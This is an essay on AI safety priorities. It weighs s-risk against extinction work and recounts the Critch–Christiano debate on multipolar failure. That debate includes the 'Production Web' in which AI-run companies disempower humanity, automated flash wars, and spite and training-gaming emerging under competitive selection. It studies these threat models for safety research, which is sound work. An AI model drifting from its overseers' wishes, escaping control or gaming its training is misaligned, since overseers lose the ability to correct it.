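In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering writes that the case for working on s-risks depends on three premises: people should focus on the long-term future, avoiding severe suffering or similar large-scale harm has priority over goals such as a flourishing future, and the best way to avoid such harm is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. People who prioritize preventing extinction often share the first premise, so most of the dispute is about the other two.

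Suppose one project would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would cut the risk of an s-risk outcome by 0.01 points. The first cut is ten times as large, so the s-risk project does more good only if its outcome is more than ten times as bad as extinction. The numbers in the table are invented, with extinction assigned a badness of 1. The last two columns multiply each cut in risk by the badness of the outcome it would prevent, then by ten for readability.

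| Who is judging | Cut in extinction risk (points) | Cut in s-risk (points) | Badness of the s-risk | Extinction project | S-risk project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks both outcomes equally bad | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Is exactly at the break-even point | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Is suffering-focused | 0.1 | 0.01 | 30 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Is suffering-focused, but thinks s-risks ten times less likely | 0.1 | 0.001 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
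| Thinks many others already work on extinction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The suffering-focused person switches to the extinction project after changing an estimate but no moral beliefs. The person in the last row has a much milder view of suffering but prefers the s-risk project, because they expect one more extinction project to achieve little. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) makes a related point with graphs of how likely each possible total value of the future is. Depending on the shape of the curve, a person who cares about the long term should focus on s-risks, on extinction, or on making good futures better.

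Suppose a universe full of happy lives is worth 1 and an empty one 0, so that extinction loses 1. If suffering counts as much as happiness, a universe full of suffering is worth −1 and loses 2, only twice as much as extinction. For it to lose ten times as much as extinction, suffering has to count nine times as much as happiness.

Futures that mix happiness and suffering need even larger weights on suffering. In a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel asked listeners to imagine a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If a happy universe is worth 1 and extinction 0, this future is worth 0.5 with equal weights. It is as bad as extinction if suffering counts three times as much as happiness, and it falls 10 short of the happy universe only at a weight of 39. Daniel thought that preventing this suffering is valuable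 on all plausible moral views, though they differ on how important it is.

The moral views that lead people to prioritize s-risks affect this calculation in different ways. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, describes views that accept extra suffering only in return for a much greater amount of good, which gives suffering a large but finite weight. On other views, no amount of good can make up for a net increase in sufficiently intense suffering, so the weight is infinite and the s-risk project ranks higher however small its effect, as long as it has one. The Asymmetry holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. It gives no special weight to the suffering of people who already exist. It raises the ratio by reducing the value of preventing extinction, because extinction no longer counts as a loss of happy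 future lives.

Critics object to both views. An infinite weight makes the ranking insensitive to probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of reducing torture outranks a certain rescue of humanity. The Asymmetry seems to count against almost any long future, since a large enough population will include some miserable lives however well everyone else is doing. Classical utilitarians reject both views and give happiness and suffering equal weight. DiGiovanni writes that, on their view, creating profoundly good lives can take priority if s-risks are relatively improbable.

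The definition of an s-risk may also cover futures that are not clearly bad. One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) preface imagined a slightly more competent humanity settling many planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today. This seems to count as an s-risk, but the commenter wasn't sure it was a bad future, and added that an explicit ethical focus might drive away potential allies. The preface's lead author replied that he had chosen research directions that were also valuable to people without CLR's moral views.

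### If one is unsure which moral view is right

DiGiovanni argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide that people who doubt suffering-focused ethics may still have reason to work on s-risks. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but severe suffering is bad under almost all of them, so preventing it is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which view is correct. He also reports an opposing argument from the philosopher William MacAskill that a person who is unsure should prevent extinction first. If humanity survives, people can reflect further and act on better moral views than today's, whereas extinction would permanently end that possibility.

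DiGiovanni counters that s-risks also tend to occur in futures where people with typical human values have lost control. Survival preserves the option to reflect only if people keep the power to act on their conclusions. They would lose that power if AI systems permanently disempowered them, and they might lose much of it if they settled distant parts of space before they had finished reflecting, because the settlements would struggle to coordinate. This weakens MacAskill's argument if extinction and disempowerment are about equally likely, but not if extinction is much more likely.

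Suffering-focused researchers have a further reason to discount work on extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares avoiding extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery that has s-risks among its possible outcomes. Reducing s-risks raises the average value of a ticket, whether or not one wants more tickets. In the earlier calculation, suppose 1% of the futures in which humanity survives contain an s-risk. Preventing extinction then slightly raises the chance of an s-risk, and at a badness of 100 the extinction project is worth nothing.

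The lottery applies more clearly to a pandemic than to AI. A pandemic that killed everyone would also end any chance that humans or their machines would settle space. A misaligned AI system that killed everyone might settle space itself and fight other systems. Someone who worries about s-risks therefore has a stronger reason to prevent extinction by AI than extinction by disease. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (Knutsson, 2025) compares suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

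DiGiovanni adds that people with different values can waste effort by working against each other. If one group lobbies governments to stop space exploration, another lobbies for it, and their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to compromise. This favors ways of reducing s-risks that people with other values can support, and preventing wars between AI systems is an obvious candidate.

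### Long odds

DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: nobody has direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents will have goals other than increasing suffering. He answers that technology raises the amount of suffering powerful agents could cause, and that most of the proposed causes of deliberate suffering have historical precedents. He compares s-risks to factory farming. Farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, rising to about 70 billion a year by 2020, and hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer.

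Several things must also happen before a threat is executed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone makes an astronomical threat, a 10% chance that the target refuses, and a 10% chance that the threatener then carries it out. The chance of all three is 0.1%. Research that removed 1% of this risk would cut it by 0.001 percentage points, so an s-risk would have to be more than a hundred times as bad as extinction for the research to do more good than the project that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points.

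Greater capability could lower these chances further if capable agents learn to avoid waste and to deter threats by refusing them. Early systems may not manage this, so executed threats remain possible. There is no past case of an astronomical threat from which to estimate whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, so anyone whose ranking depends on the difference is relying largely on judgment.

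Even researchers who prioritize s-risks distrust detailed scenarios. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) calls his own examples informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because the rest may be as hard to foresee as the atomic bomb was in the Middle Ages. He adds that people tend to overrate whichever example comes to mind most easily. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he avoids individual scenarios, which he considers highly speculative, and looks for conditions that would make many s-risks more likely or more severe.

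Baumann's warning is a problem for researchers who rank conflict first among the s-risks. If most of the danger comes from causes that nobody has imagined, work on AI threats can remove only a small part of it. Conflict might still matter as a risk factor. Baumann points out that war tends to encourage sadism, tribalism and the desire for revenge, so preventing large conflicts could reduce several kinds of s-risk at once, including some he didn't foresee.

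Speculative work can still be worth doing if it is easy enough. DiGiovanni thinks that reducing s-risks from AI may require solving only some smaller problems within alignment, such as roughly steering a system's preferences. He adds a condition, important for CLR, that these problems must be hard or obscure enough that nobody else would solve them anyway.

### Other routes to the same outcome

Researchers who want to reduce s-risks also have to divide their attention between conflict and other causes. Baumann sorts s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects, agential ones, which some agent intends, and natural ones, such as the suffering of wild animals on many planets. He worries less about natural s-risks than about the other two kinds, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. Threats made in a war are one of several kinds of agential s-risk.

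The historical evidence is strongest for incidental suffering. Slaveholders and factory farmers mostly wanted cheap production, and future agents who are as indifferent to suffering might force digital minds to do computational work. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of an AI that runs simulations to predict what people would do in a conflict. If the simulated people can feel, the simulations cause suffering, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called mindcrime. Baumann adds that suffering might be useful for learning, since animals evolved to learn from pain.

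In the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, another commenter used this possibility against Shah, arguing that if an intergalactic civilization spent just 0.01% of its resources on simulations of nature or very realistic video games with suffering inhabitants, the total suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Shah agreed that he should have limited his claim to the biggest kinds of s-risk, where there is "widespread optimization for suffering". Whether conflict comes first therefore depends partly on whether a small chance of deliberately maximized suffering outweighs a larger chance of careless suffering. DiGiovanni notes that digital workers are unlikely to suffer by default if it turns out to be very easy to design ones that don't, but nobody yet knows whether it will be easy.

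Malevolent people are another possible cause. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) infers from this in its guide that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power. With advanced AI, a dictator like this could stay in power and inflict suffering indefinitely. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing this may be easier than influencing AI systems, since people are more predictable. CLR has supported work on malevolence, although its agenda doesn't cover the topic.

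AI systems might themselves become malevolent. Competitive training might select for spite, and a system could also copy vengeful behavior from human text. CLR's current work on model personas responds to this worry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) calls malicious personas an alignment failure that is especially concerning for s-risks. A malevolent AI could cause suffering without a bargaining failure.

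The last route is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to reduce suffering, but a small error reverses its aim. Most alignment failures would not produce an AI that tries to increase suffering, because most goals an AI could have are indifferent to it. A near miss could, because the AI's goals already involve suffering. DiGiovanni cites a harmless case at OpenAI in 2019, where a bug in training made a language model produce the outputs that people rated worst instead of avoiding them. If near misses are a large share of the danger, some alignment work increases s-risk by giving AI systems goals that are close to the right ones but slightly wrong.

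Threats and near misses become possible only when some powerful agent cares about suffering, so spreading concern for suffering carries a risk as well as a benefit. CLR's surrogate goals are an attempt to keep the benefit and remove the risk, at least for threats. A system with a surrogate goal would respond to a threat to do something harmless as if it were a threat to cause suffering, so a threatener would have no need to threaten real harm.

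None of these alternatives clearly beats conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) bases its choice on threats being both severe and neglected. In its agenda for measuring AI behavior, dated 2024 on its *Research* page, CLR still described its main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between AI systems. But a suffering-focused person who thinks dictators or careless economies are more likely could reasonably work on those instead, and many of the arguments for CLR's moral priorities would support that choice.

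### When nobody knows whether the work helps

The strongest objection for people who accept CLR's ethics is that they may not know whether a given project reduces or increases s-risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this cluelessness, where an action's long-run effects could easily outweigh the foreseeable ones and nobody can tell whether those long-run effects are good or bad.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conflict project has a 55% chance of cutting s-risk by 0.01 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it cuts the risk by 0.001 points, so the break-even badness rises from ten to a hundred. If the odds are reversed, the project does harm on average. Someone who is unsure whether the chance of success is closer to 45% or 55% therefore can't tell whether the project is good, and a larger moral weight increases the expected benefit or harm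 without showing which to expect.

Besides making threats more credible, the work could backfire in other ways. Persuading people to care about more kinds of minds could lead a future civilization to create more of them, some with miserable lives. In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it better understood when trying to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. It is unclear even whether humanity's survival would increase or reduce suffering. If alien civilizations are less compassionate than people, human settlement of space might prevent suffering that they would otherwise cause. For this reason, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes humanity's expected effect on s-risks as "double-tailed".

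DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk offers two ways to limit the problem. One is to look for states of the world that will last a very long time once they begin, such as rule by an AI system that protects its own goals. Someone who knows which of two such states is worse needs to predict only the near-term events that lead to one or the other. He admits that this approach can be very hard, because people may not know which lasting states are worse. The other way is to help later generations, who will know more, for example by spreading norms against risking immense suffering. This helps only if the things that strengthen later generations don't also strengthen people who would cause s-risks.

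DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially undiscovered ways it could backfire. An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims for in some broad variable would do more good than harm. Reducing destructive conflict between AI systems seems to meet this standard, since it is hard to think of a common moral view that would favor more of it. But a project also has to move the variable in the right direction without doing damage elsewhere, which is much less certain for research that gives AI systems new ways to make commitments.

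Some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's own researchers have gone further. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé propose that people set aside consequences about which they are clueless and decide based on the rest. They conclude that this favors helping people and animals in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. If they are right, Baumann's first premise fails, and so does the case for prioritizing s-risks, however bad s-risks would be.

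This objection gives a suffering-focused person little reason to move to mainstream alignment work. DiGiovanni thinks alignment would help by keeping power from AI systems with dangerous goals, which might be especially willing to start conflicts. But alignment could also give a cruel ruler reliable control of a powerful system, produce near misses, or help people spread sentient life without much concern for its welfare. He thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

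## Whether aligning each AI system would prevent conflict between them

Someone can accept that AI systems might bargain badly and still see little point in studying it. If each system reliably does what its user wants, and users don't want ruinous wars, alignment research may already cover most of the problem. Critch and Christiano argued about this in the comments under two of Critch's essays, in November 2020 and the spring of 2021. Because each had to answer the other's objections, their exchange shows more clearly than the formal papers where they disagree about priorities. They were writing before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, about systems that did not exist yet.

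### One person or many, one system or many

In Critch and Krueger's labels, which run from single/single to multi/multi, the number of people comes first and the number of AI systems second.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human stakeholder | Single/single: a person and her assistant | Single/multi: a company and its fleet of delivery robots |
| Several human stakeholders | Multi/single: governments that share control of one system | Multi/multi: rival companies, each with its own systems |

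An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one person. Intent alignment, as Christiano defined it, belongs in the top left cell.

Critch and Krueger argue that the world will not long have just one stakeholder controlling one powerful AI system, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share of control over any such system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will build their own.

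The thesis doesn't show that anyone has to prepare for the other cells in advance. Critch and Krueger admit that people might coordinate well enough without new technical tools, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Their counterexample is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to cause one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They argue only that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems in technical detail before a crisis requires the answers, and they don't predict which precedent AI will follow.

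### A catastrophe that nobody intends

Critch's 2020 essay recommended multi-agent research but did not describe how a lack of it could lead to human extinction. He tried to fill that gap in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), whose main story he calls the Production Web.

In the story, a new algorithm lets software manage a company's staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They replace their human workers, on generous terms. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. People receive large amounts of cheap goods, which makes it almost impossible to prove harm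 in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can stop them, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it tends towards one result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, she soon catches up, and if the leader drops back, somebody else leads. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company at a time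 could fail in the same way, because competitive pressure would bring in another to do the same job.

In a shorter story, two countries each build a system to watch the other's weapons and retaliate automatically against an attack. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Critch points out that having human officers retaliate under public orders would make little difference if the system misinformed them, since the countries would still be using threats to deter threats.

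Critch thought aligning the systems and reducing the pressure on them were both valuable, and arguably both necessary. Christiano accepted much of this, agreeing that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any story about human extinction and that AI could make coordination easier or harder. They disagreed about what had gone wrong in the Production Web.

### Whether the companies in the story are aligned

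Christiano thought that good single/single alignment would mostly resolve Critch's stories. He asked why any company would aim at production for its own sake if its systems served its shareholders, and how the shareholders came to lose their profits. If the machines could still secure electricity and new factories, he saw no reason why aligned machines would not work as hard to secure food and oxygen. He also thought an aligned chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, read the stories the same way.

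Critch answered with a more detailed scenario. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board often, and the board corrects it. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop. The software warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none of them arranges it. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is unsafe to count almost perfect alignment as perfect. A system that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right.

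Christiano considers this chief executive plainly misaligned. A system that satisfies its owner with each decision but drifts ever further from what the owner really wants is, in his view, a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about how much work the check-ins take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly off course and the boards are at fault for rushing. If each one took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the boards have an alignment problem that is too much work for them to fix.

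So the disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Another commenter's example helps show what would remain in dispute if everyone used the word the same way. Two systems each put 90% of their weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. In an illustration with invented numbers, a system that grabs resources takes 100 units from the other and lowers the condition of the Earth, which both care about, by 10 points. Grabbing therefore changes its own score by 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the other's by −0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = −19.

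| | Second system holds back | Second system grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First system holds back | 0, 0 | −19, 1 |
| First system grabs | 1, −19 | −18, −18 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, in which both systems grab and end up far worse off by a standard that is nine-tenths human. With ten such systems instead of two, the Earth would lose 100 points.

If the 10% weight on resources is a training error, alignment research is a good remedy. Grabbing is the better choice only when that weight is above one-eleventh, so reducing it from 10% to 9% would end the conflict. But the 10% could also be what the owners want. Each owner might care mostly about the world and a little about market share, and each system might serve its owner perfectly. The table would be the same, but better alignment would not end the conflict, and the owners would need an agreement.

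Kosoy allowed that systems aligned to different users might fall into a tragedy of the commons, and that designing them in particular ways might prevent it. Critch replied that this was what he meant.

Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he claimed that reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. He therefore thought that anyone who wants to help should study existing coordination problems and improve the institutions that deal with them. He considered this generally more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice, which studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Critch held that AI does change the problem. He agreed that institutions are valuable, but thought Christiano underrated what technical work could do for them. His example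 was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a deal automatically. He argued that a technical insight had changed how people cooperate, though he didn't claim that blockchains would save the world.

Christiano's comparison with people is only partly reassuring. People have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but they also fought two world wars only twenty-one years apart. If AI systems coordinate about as well as people do, alignment prevents the Production Web scenario but leaves the ordinary danger of war, possibly with much less time for anyone to change course.

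### How much it costs to look after people

Critch's story also depends on companies that neglect people outcompeting those that look after them. Christiano thought the advantage would be far too small for that. He imagined an economy in which the average owner saves and reinvests 99% of income, while someone who spends more on human welfare saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is smaller, nearer a third. On the same assumption, someone who had to spend half their income on looking after people would keep only about 1% of their original share. Christiano's argument therefore depends on human safety and comfort costing very little compared with what such an economy can produce.

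Critch agreed that the cost is tiny in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when several powerful AI developers are racing. He described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A cares mainly about efficient business and makes A a little more productive in ways too subtle to alarm anyone. A starts to threaten B, so B lets a similar subculture grow. Through small steps like these, power passes to people who don't care much about human survival and whose AI systems are perfectly loyal to them.

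Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for influence. Critch suggested that copying the efficient subculture is often the easiest way to gain influence, and that groups with simple, shared values may coordinate better than groups with complicated ones. Christiano couldn't reconcile this with a story about competing companies. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals, because both valued production, would lose money and shrink. Critch answered that companies that had become very good at negotiating could still make deals that helped both, and they didn't pursue the point further. Critch's story depends on the machines being good at bargaining over production and bad at bargaining over human survival, which he explained by saying that production is the simpler goal. That is possible, but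 it doesn't fully answer Christiano's question about why such a combination would arise.

Carl Shulman, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since at least 2010, thought governments would stop the process. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two-fifths of the world's output. Governments like these regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If alignment worked well enough that a government's AI adviser wouldn't lie about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would know they were about to die, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, and contrasted it with climate policy, where they have to make sacrifices for others.

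Shulman made two exceptions. The balance could change if small companies or countries matched the great powers before anyone could block them. The United States and China might also wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought this unlikely. He expected reasonably good single/single alignment to remove most of the danger, and thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

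In reply, Critch estimated a chance of 10% or more this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments more willing to regulate. Both were personal judgments, and he gave no calculation for them. Anyone who shares these estimates has a strong reason to work on coordination, but the Production Web alone gives readers little reason to adopt them.

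### When developers release a system

The dispute over the value of alignment research depended on what companies do with safer technology once they have it. Critch and Christiano discussed this in the comments under Critch's 2020 essay, using the example of robustness research, which tries to make systems behave well in situations they never encountered in training. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability, in which case better research brings the release date forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its combined reliability and speed are high enough.

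A made-up case shows the difference. A system has a reliability of 60 and a speed of 70, and each improves by one point a month. A research project adds 6 points of reliability today.

| Rule for release | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 70 | After 10 months: reliability 70, speed 80 | After 4 months: reliability 70, speed 74 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | After 10 months: reliability 70, speed 80 | After 7 months: reliability 73, speed 77 |

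Under Critch's rule, single/single research makes the released system no more reliable and gives the world six months less to prepare. Under Christiano's rule, the system keeps half the gain in reliability and arrives three months early. Someone who accepts Critch's rule can therefore believe that single/single research works and still think it is nearly worthless for human survival.

In 2021, Critch expected companies to ask whether an AI system was reliable enough to protect or increase their competitive advantage, rather than whether it was reliable enough to take part in a world economy that keeps people alive. Companies that stop at the lower standard can then race to the bottom on human control. Critch thought that laws and technical tools for cooperation could both raise that standard.

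Christiano saw a contradiction here. If reliability alone decides when companies release a system, they shouldn't adopt less reliable systems to gain capability, yet in the Production Web they do, even at ruinous cost to their own shareholders. Critch replied that he had only ever claimed that companies require a minimum standard of reliability, not that they maximize it. This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that companies can choose between safer and faster systems, so making the safer ones more competitive will change some of their choices. Critch later agreed that alignment research would make the trade-off less tempting and that better alignment is good for any given release date. Neither persuaded the other about how companies decide, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements covered much of the relevant information.

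Critch also argued that large technology companies will pay for alignment research themselves, because they want their products to do what they want. They have less reason to pay for research on how rival companies and countries could govern one another's AI systems. Critch said he would change his advice to new researchers if trillion-dollar companies ever stopped trying to make their systems obey them. Christiano answered that the companies in Critch's story are trying hard to do this and failing. Commercial interest makes alignment less neglected, but it doesn't show that the companies will succeed, and it is weak evidence of how much another researcher would help them.

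### How much the ranking matters to one researcher

A week after Critch's essay appeared, Christiano published his own catastrophe story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Rohin Shah summarized both for the Alignment Newsletter and found them very similar. He thought Critch framed his story mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano framed his as a failure of alignment, but that both stories depended on both failures and would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either one.

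Shah then asked which failure to work on. He guessed that in technical research, all else equal, one more researcher would do more good working on intent alignment. But he thought it mattered much more which topic the researcher found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. He complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the best use of an extra researcher, people thought he was telling alignment researchers to stop. He worried that almost everyone who cared about extinction from AI worked on alignment, and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

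Christiano thought Critch had invited the misunderstanding. Critch had called contributions to alignment generally unhelpful to existential safety in the 2020 essay, and in 2021 was still advising new researchers to choose bargaining over alignment. Even so, Christiano wasn't claiming that alignment mattered most. Shah added that Critch had convinced him in earlier conversations that it isn't very important to determine which is better on the margin.

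That narrows the dispute a good deal, at least between these three people at that time. The dispute remains for anyone dividing a budget, because a funder can't follow personal interest the way a researcher can.

### When aligned systems could still fight

The Production Web is a hard case for Critch because it unfolds slowly, while boards and governments with good advisers can see it happening. A war could leave them much less time to respond. In the discussion with Shulman, another commenter rewrote Critch's flash war so that nobody in it is reckless or disloyal. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be competent. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, report them honestly, and persuade their leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

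Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at making them. He argued that an AI trusted to launch nuclear weapons without human direction ought to be able to forecast where its policy could lead. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many fields and assume it was just as good at these decisions, especially under pressure from rivals. The commenter added that leaders who judged correctly might do so only because researchers had already built tests of how AI systems behave in conflicts.

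Clifton and colleagues generalized this kind of case in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last essay in their Center on Long-Term Risk series. They set aside wars that the overseers want, which call for different remedies, and examine "unendorsed conflict", which the human in charge would have rejected on reflection when deploying the system. They judge by the moment of deployment because a leader's approval during the fighting may mean little, as in the rewritten flash war.

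Aligned systems would end up in such a conflict only if a system lacked some skill it needs for cooperation or misunderstood what its overseer wants from a conflict, and if consulting the overseer also failed to correct the mistake. The second condition is hard to meet, because an aligned system is trying to find out what its overseer wants and should check before doing anything irreversible.

In the earlier dispute over a stake of 100, A could risk an unwanted war by misunderstanding how much war would cost its owner. With a war cost of 20, A did better to demand 90 and risk a war than to take a certain 50. But if war would in fact cost A's owner 45, the same demand is worth only 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × (30 − 45) = 48, and the owner would rather settle. If A believed the cost was 20, it would run a 40% risk of a war its owner would have refused, while trying to do exactly what the owner wanted.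 A could avoid this by asking its owner about the cost of war, if there were time.

Clifton and colleagues distinguish preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, from preferences about how to think through a difficult bargaining problem. An owner may have no settled view about which standard of fairness to insist on, or how long to deliberate before making a binding commitment, so asking the owner for instructions won't do much to clear up a misunderstanding.

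A system may also fail through lack of skill. It may know its owner's wishes perfectly and still misjudge the other side, for example by locking in a demand because it wrongly expects the other side to yield. Clifton and colleagues want researchers to study how to keep aligned systems from locking in bad commitments early, and how to stop AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining from going wrong. This research could produce a manual for overseers, possibly including advice to keep their systems from some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

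The likelihood of such a gap in skill depends partly on how developers build the systems. One commenter under Critch's essay argued that if a system chooses actions by predicting what a well-informed person would approve, its bargaining ability should rise with its general ability, and it should avoid obviously destructive strategies because people would disapprove of them. A system that learned to bargain by trial and error against other systems could have strategic habits that nobody would approve. The case for specialized conflict research is therefore stronger for systems trained by trial and error.

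Clifton and colleagues say that successful alignment would remove many causes of conflict, and they don't present the two fields as rivals. If a system acquires a preference for conflict that its developers didn't want, it is clearly misaligned, and work on methods to find and remove that preference is alignment research aimed at a specific fault.

### When alignment fails

Conflict research might also help if nobody succeeds in aligning AI systems. Clifton and colleagues admit that steering a misaligned system's behaviour in a conflict seems difficult. They have more hope for crude changes to its preferences than for fine control over how it bargains. For example, developers might fail to make a system share their goals but still avoid making it want to hurt others.

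Their example extends a thought experiment from alignment research, in which an AI called SmartVault guards a vault and reports to its owners. In their version, developers train two SmartVaults side by side and keep whichever earns the higher reward. One action gives the first system a reward of 10 and its rival 12. Another gives the first system 8 and its rival 4. A system trained only to raise its own reward should choose the first action. Under competitive selection, it has to choose the second, because developers discard the system with the lower reward. Over many rounds, this kind of training could produce the spite that Clifton worried about.

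Developers can foresee that AI systems might become spiteful towards one another without knowing what the systems really want. Clifton and colleagues draw a comparison with human evolution: an observer might not have guessed which goals people would end up with, but could have predicted from the structure of the competition that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another. By the same reasoning, a developer who stops rewarding systems for beating each other removes one pressure towards spite, even if the systems still lie to the developer.

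Developers would have to apply the remedy early, since a capable system may at some point start behaving well only because it has worked out how training scores its behavior. From then on, developers could learn little about its goals from its rewards, which may no longer shape those goals. The danger also depends on what a system learns. It might learn to harm one familiar rival and leave everyone else alone, although Clifton and colleagues think training in several environments that reward spite could teach the simpler and more dangerous rule of harming whomever it meets. They add that systems trained alone also encounter other agents in some form, so rewarding considerate behavior early may be easy to try.

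Alignment research and conflict research are hard to rank separately because alignment research can also reduce conflict. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of success, and that catastrophic conflict has a 1% chance if it succeeds and a 5% chance if it fails. The total risk of conflict is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. An alignment project that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would cut that risk by 0.04 percentage points. A conflict project would have to remove about 1.5% of the total conflict risk to match that reduction, without counting alignment's other benefits. But if conflict were just as likely between aligned systems as between misaligned ones, the alignment project would not reduce it.

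Clifton and colleagues concluded that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and asked only that some of the field's effort go directly to research on conflict. They also accepted that aligned AI assistants might later do much of this research, and that researchers should therefore put off the questions that can wait.

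## Whether bargaining problems can be left to later AI systems

If aligned AI assistants could later do much of the research on conflict, people may have little reason to do it now. Carl Shulman took this view of multi-agent reinforcement learning in his 2021 exchange with Critch. He doubted that technical work on it was particularly helpful, because smart systems aligned with their users can do it. He thought the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between people who are still developing the technology.

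Kosoy suggested in the same discussion that solving alignment for one system and one user might be enough, because developers could then ask the aligned system to design cooperative ones, even if it isn't cooperative itself. She added that uncooperative systems have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that their rivals will do the same. She called this plausible and wanted more research on it.

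Her claim about incentives holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a system rewrites itself so that it disarms only if it can see that its rival has made the same change. It still arms and gets −2 against an unchanged rival, but it gets −1 instead of −2 against a changed one. If rewriting has no downside of its own, a 1% chance that the rival has changed is reason enough to do it.

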